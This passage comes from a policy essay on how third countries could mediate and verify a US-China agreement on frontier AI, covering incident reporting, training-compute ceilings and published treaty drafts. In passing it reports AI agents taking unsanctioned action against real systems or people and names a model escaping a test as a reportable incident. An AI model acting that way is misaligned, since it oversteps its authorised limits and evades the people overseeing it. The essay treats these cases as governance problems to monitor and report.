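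Singapore responded by asking the United States about "trusted access" to chips for its companies, The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but could help American officials check how companies there use their chips. According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, he added that his government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore deploy the chips. That knowledge would be valuable to a verifier. However, Chinese officials may suspect that a Singaporean inspector would also report to Washington, and the United States could tighten or relax the licences while Singapore was mediating.

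Foreign experts can also lose access to the models. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Brookings explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. A similar order during an inspection would stop a joint verifier's foreign staff from working, unless the treaty exempted them.

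China can also put pressure on third states through its control of critical minerals and its trade with them. Since few capable governments are free from pressure by either power, negotiators may do better to combine brokers with different exposures than to search for one that neither power can pressure.

### A worked negotiation

Suppose the United States, China, three American developers and two Chinese developers are negotiating over two proposals. Under the first, the developers would report serious incidents, such as a model escaping from a test, within three days. Under the second, they would keep their training runs below a ceiling and admit inspectors.

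The main obstacle to incident reporting is fear of how others will use the reports. A developer could face lawsuits, and its government could face accusations of having ordered an attack. An office in a third country could receive the reports, remove the names and warn other developers about the weakness involved. It would probably have enough reports to make individual companies hard to identify. Schwab and colleagues mention that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases in ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Developers might still read others' reports and withhold their own, so the office could also accept reports from victims, such as Hugging Face.

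The ceiling raises all the obstacles except the venue. The United States may think China is exaggerating which terms it would refuse. China may object that an equal ceiling preserves the American lead, and each will fear that the other is training models in secret. The developers cannot settle the ceiling among themselves, partly because the American ones could break competition law by doing so. The two governments would therefore have to negotiate it and bind their own companies to it. The developers could separately work out with the verifier what inspectors may see, which is where their technical knowledge is most useful.

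The next table compares three ways of brokering both proposals. All its entries are inferences.

| Task | Switzerland alone | Coalition of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Britain and Pakistan as mediators, with a separate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start the talks** | Easy | Hard, because China would distrust all three | Slower, because the team must first agree on its approach |
| **Handle incident reports** | Good | Poor, because chip makers have a stake in the developers' success | Good, if the verifier keeps reports confidential |
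| **Agree on a ceiling** | Can carry drafts but has little influence | Can apply pressure, but may provoke retaliation | Each mediator can explain the other side's terms to its friend |
| **Detect a breach** | Would need a new agency | Has sales records, but cannot see how buyers use chips | Good at known sites, weaker at secret ones |
| **Respond to a breach** | Can only criticise | Strong but slow | Reports it to both powers, which must respond |

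Switzerland could set up the incident office quickly. It would need only discretion and competent staff, not leverage, and the summit in June 2027 would be a natural occasion to announce the office. But Swiss mediators could easily preside over years of polite talks about the ceiling while the developers kept training larger models.

The leading developers depend on the members of the chip-supplier coalition, but this gives the coalition less leverage than it appears to. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* identifies it as a bottleneck in the supply chain. But refusing to sell new machines would reduce the supply of chips only gradually, and would not stop a training run on chips that a developer already owned. It would also hurt China less than the United States, because the Netherlands already blocks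 sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China. The coalition could offer to allow those sales as a reward, but this would help China make more of the chips that the agreement was meant to control. Cutting off high-speed memory, which AI chips need and which South Korean companies mostly make, would work faster than withholding machines.

The United States would also retaliate. Brookings expects that even a cooperative project among middle powers could lead Washington to attach conditions to chip licences or exploit its security ties. Such conditions could affect Japan's Noetra project, which develops AI for industry and plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings therefore advises these countries not to use their position in the supply chain as leverage. They could contribute more safely by giving the verifier their sales records, which would show where to look for undeclared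 chips.

A balanced team would have the best chance of brokering agreement on a ceiling, though the evidence from civil wars is stronger that such teams help parties reach agreements than that they make agreements last. A team of two would also be small enough to coordinate. Britain could tell Washington which Chinese objections were serious, and Pakistan could tell Beijing which American ones were. Neither knows much independently about the other side's laboratories, so they would need the verifier's data to add anything to what the powers could tell each other.

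The verifier should be separate from the mediator, because a mediator wants its own agreement to survive. A mediator who found a small breach might be tempted to overlook it, and parties would be less candid with a mediator who might later inspect them. American, Chinese and third-country specialists could visit data centres together and send the same findings to both governments at the same time. A separate verifier could still fail if a government stopped admitting inspectors, as Russia did under New START.

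The parties could start with the Swiss office for incident reports and bring in the balanced team when they are ready to discuss a ceiling. The case for the office is fairly strong, since using it would require little of anyone. Bringing in the team makes sense only if both governments want a ceiling, and there is little sign of that yet.

### Comparison with published treaty proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed drafts, gives outsiders a much smaller role. It puts the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council, which other states could join later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions, but each power would also gather its own evidence on whether the other was complying. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence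 Research Institute, which thinks that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction.

Their proposal would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would stop training that developers were already doing in early 2025. The ceiling in the worked negotiation could be set higher.

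The draft concentrates on cheating, where it largely agrees with the method above. Two powers that distrust everyone else will want to check for themselves. Joint measurements would still help when American and Chinese inspectors disagreed about whether a run had broken the limit. Scher and colleagues expect the political will for an agreement to come from leaders' understanding of the danger. If leaders in only one capital understood it, or if the leaders disagreed about shares, mediators would have work to do before the council could exist. The draft also allows for a gradual start with transparency and confidence-building, which would fit an early agreement on incident reports.

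An agreement that concentrates power in the United States and China could cause trouble with other countries. Scher and colleagues think the two powers could bring in nearly all of them by offering security and access to AI or, if necessary, by imposing sanctions. They estimate that without global enforcement, a joint American and Chinese halt would last perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. Other governments would therefore have some bargaining power, and might use it to demand a say. Mediators from outside the two blocs could find out what those governments wanted before the two powers finished the text.

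*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that gives more power to independent bodies. An international network of AI safety institutes would audit the largest models and could pause their development, making it both verifier and enforcer. Few institutes are ready for that. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied could act on what they discovered. The United States would also be unlikely to let a foreign institute stop an American company. It might more readily accept a network that published its findings and left each government to stop its own developers.

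Schwab and colleagues conclude that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that bind frontier developers, but can build the machinery such treaties need. This supports giving middle powers the verification and technical work and leaving the central bargain to the two powers.

An agreement would still need a chair after signature, and the proposals suggest that the chair would be busy. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposed thresholds for regulating training, which ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference among people who all want international controls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, so after two years a run at the same ceiling could achieve what once took nine times as much computing. One proposal in the review has governments meet in Geneva at least once a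 year to revise the threshold, while another suggests doing so as often as every couple of months.

### If nobody has leverage over both powers

One objection to the method is that nobody could act as guarantor. No combination of the candidates above could reliably punish a great power. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty between NATO members and China and assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

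The two powers can punish each other, however, by returning to the race. Suppose the payoffs in the earlier example (50 each if both pause, 40 each if both race, 70 for racing in secret) are monthly, and the agreement has two years left. A power that cheats gets 20 a month more than under the agreement until inspectors catch it. The other side then starts racing too, and the cheat gets 10 a month less than under the agreement. If inspectors take three months to catch it, the cheat gains 60 and then loses 210. It gains overall only if it goes undetected for more than eight months.

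A verifier can therefore replace a guarantor if it is quick enough. But the threat weakens towards the end of an agreement. If inspectors need three months, a party gains by cheating once fewer than nine months remain, so the parties would have to renew the agreement before then. Finke sees a related danger in fixed expiry dates, which would let developers prepare for the end of the limit. He recommends a fixed period after which an organisation created at the start of the agreement would decide the conditions for relaxing the limit.

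The calculation also assumes that the cheated side can catch up. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a run hidden for eight months could change which country was ahead. He mentions proposals for signatories to jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key, but he does not assume that such a system will be available. Without one, the objection is strongest against agreements under which one secret violation could give a cheat a decisive lead. It is much weaker against incident reports or limits set well below that point.

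### When a broker with leverage becomes a party

Another objection is that any country strong enough to enforce the agreement will want to help write it. If the Netherlands promised to withhold ASML's machines from a power that broke the limit, it would risk one of its most important companies. It would reasonably ask for compensation and a vote on the limit. Scher and colleagues would allow states with "specific leverage over AI development" to join their Executive Council, which would openly make such a country a party to the agreement.

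Each new party with a veto makes agreement harder, because the terms must satisfy it too. A chip-supplying state might want a higher ceiling than either power does, since developers who train smaller models buy fewer chips. It could also use its position to bargain over unrelated trade disputes.

But an interested guarantor can still be useful, as the United States was after Camp David. Egypt and Israel knew its interests and could take them into account. The chip-supplying states could similarly join the talks as parties, state what they wanted in return for enforcing the limit, and leave the mediation to others. The two powers would then have to decide whether stronger enforcement was worth granting those requests.
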